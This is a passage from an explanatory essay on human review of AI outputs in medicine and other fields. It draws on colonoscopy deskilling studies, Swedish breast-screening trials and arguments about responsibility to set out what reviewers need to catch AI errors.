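This doesn't prove that AI eroded the doctors' skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 when those done with AI are included. The doctors may therefore have been busier or more tired, he said. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, which suggests that the growths they missed were mostly less dangerous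 ones.

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted those that found a polyp of at least 5 mm (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*).

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
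| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The small differences between the first and last columns could be due to chance. AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but once they no longer had it, they did no better or worse than before they used it, after adjustment for differences between patients.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The experienced Norwegian doctors could still have lost about five points, nearly as much as the Polish doctors, because the uncertainty range includes a fall of that size. The Norwegian doctors also stopped using AI, whereas the Polish ones kept switching between days with it and days without. Doctors who expect to have AI again the next day may search less carefully without it. If that explains the Polish result, the cause is a habit, which a hospital could correct faster than a lost skill.

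### Where dividing the work succeeded

Breast screening provides the best evidence that people and AI can share a task well. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women either to this standard screening or to screening in which AI scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

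Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that when radiologists used AI, their reading work fell by 44% and they found 29% more cancers. The harder test was how many cancers were diagnosed between screenings, because those include cancers that screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results.

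| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that the new routine was not meaningfully worse. The researchers didn't test AI without a radiologist, so the trial doesn't show how much the radiologists added.

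The radiologists spent their second reading on the riskiest cases, whereas the reviewer of 1,000 outputs gave every case the same attention. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI did different parts of a task, though they warn that this is only an association. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar approach, in which the machine lists every answer it rates as plausible. If the list has one answer, that answer becomes the decision, and if it has several, a person chooses among them.

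Professional pledges could allow some outputs to get more review than others. A rule requiring two readers for every output would have prevented the Swedish routine's savings. A translation company could likewise send a consent form to two linguists and a car park notice to one.

### Accuracy, authority and responsibility

Even if a machine makes fewer mistakes than the person reviewing it, the lack of a correct answer can be a reason to leave a decision with the person. A patient may prefer four good months at home to seven in hospital, and even a perfect prediction of survival can't settle which she should prefer. Green proposes letting an algorithm decide largely alone where it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, but leaving decisions that need a lot of discretion to people, who would use the algorithm only if research shows that it helps them.

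When a professional has authority over a decision, the people affected can also challenge it, as when a client asks an accountant to explain and reconsider a tax position. Also, one faulty model can repeat the same mistake in thousands of places before anyone notices, whereas a thousand accountants will make different mistakes.

These are good reasons, but in the second row of the table, giving the reviewer the last word adds 3.9 errors per 1,000 outputs. That may be acceptable in a criminal court, but it is harder to defend for reading routine blood tests. The people affected by the added errors, usually patients, ought to know about them.

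Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer needs four things to be effective: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. The first three are also the conditions for moral responsibility. A doctor with four seconds for each message lacks the knowledge, so by this reasoning it is wrong to blame her for the errors she approves, even though her name is on them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) of an "illusion of human control" when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

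People can keep authority over an AI system without approving each output. Gaube and colleagues distinguish correcting single outputs from monitoring a system's performance over weeks, and from enforcing rules and contracts. A hospital safety officer who sees that a tool has started missing strokes, and can switch it off the same day, may have more control than many doctors who approve its outputs one at a time.

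### What a reviewer needs

The trials and the arithmetic point to five conditions for effective review.

Reviewers need enough time to consult something besides the AI's output. The time needed depends on the task, and a manager can estimate it by timing a few careful reviews before setting a quota. When the tool improves, reviewers could spend the hours saved on the riskiest items, as in Sweden, instead of briefly reviewing more items.

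Reviewers also need independent information. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This triple reading did better than two radiologists alone. Answering first wasn't enough for the dermatologists, because their later check relied on sources the tool had picked. A separate search would have been a stronger test.

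Human review keeps humans in control only if reviewers are free in practice to overrule the machine. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, imagines an expert having to defend overruling the machine after a mistake. Agreeing with it may feel safer. An employer can reduce this pressure by also asking reviewers to justify approvals that turned out badly, and by not counting each refusal as lost time.

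Regular practice without AI is a sensible precaution, although the evidence that skills decline with AI use is mixed. Organisations that record the results also learn how well their people perform unaided. Practising on past cases would avoid denying current patients a tool that helps them.

Finally, somebody has to measure how many errors the reviewers catch. An organisation could mix 50 known errors into the normal work and count how many survive, removing them before they reach anyone. With a true rate of 60%, the margin of error would be

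1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.14,

or 14 percentage points, which is crude but enough to tell a careful reviewer from one who approves nearly everything. A second expert should also look at a sample of the reviewer's changes, to see how often she spoiled something that was right. With both figures and the tool's own error rate, the organisation can work out whether to review everything, only the risky part, or less than it does now.
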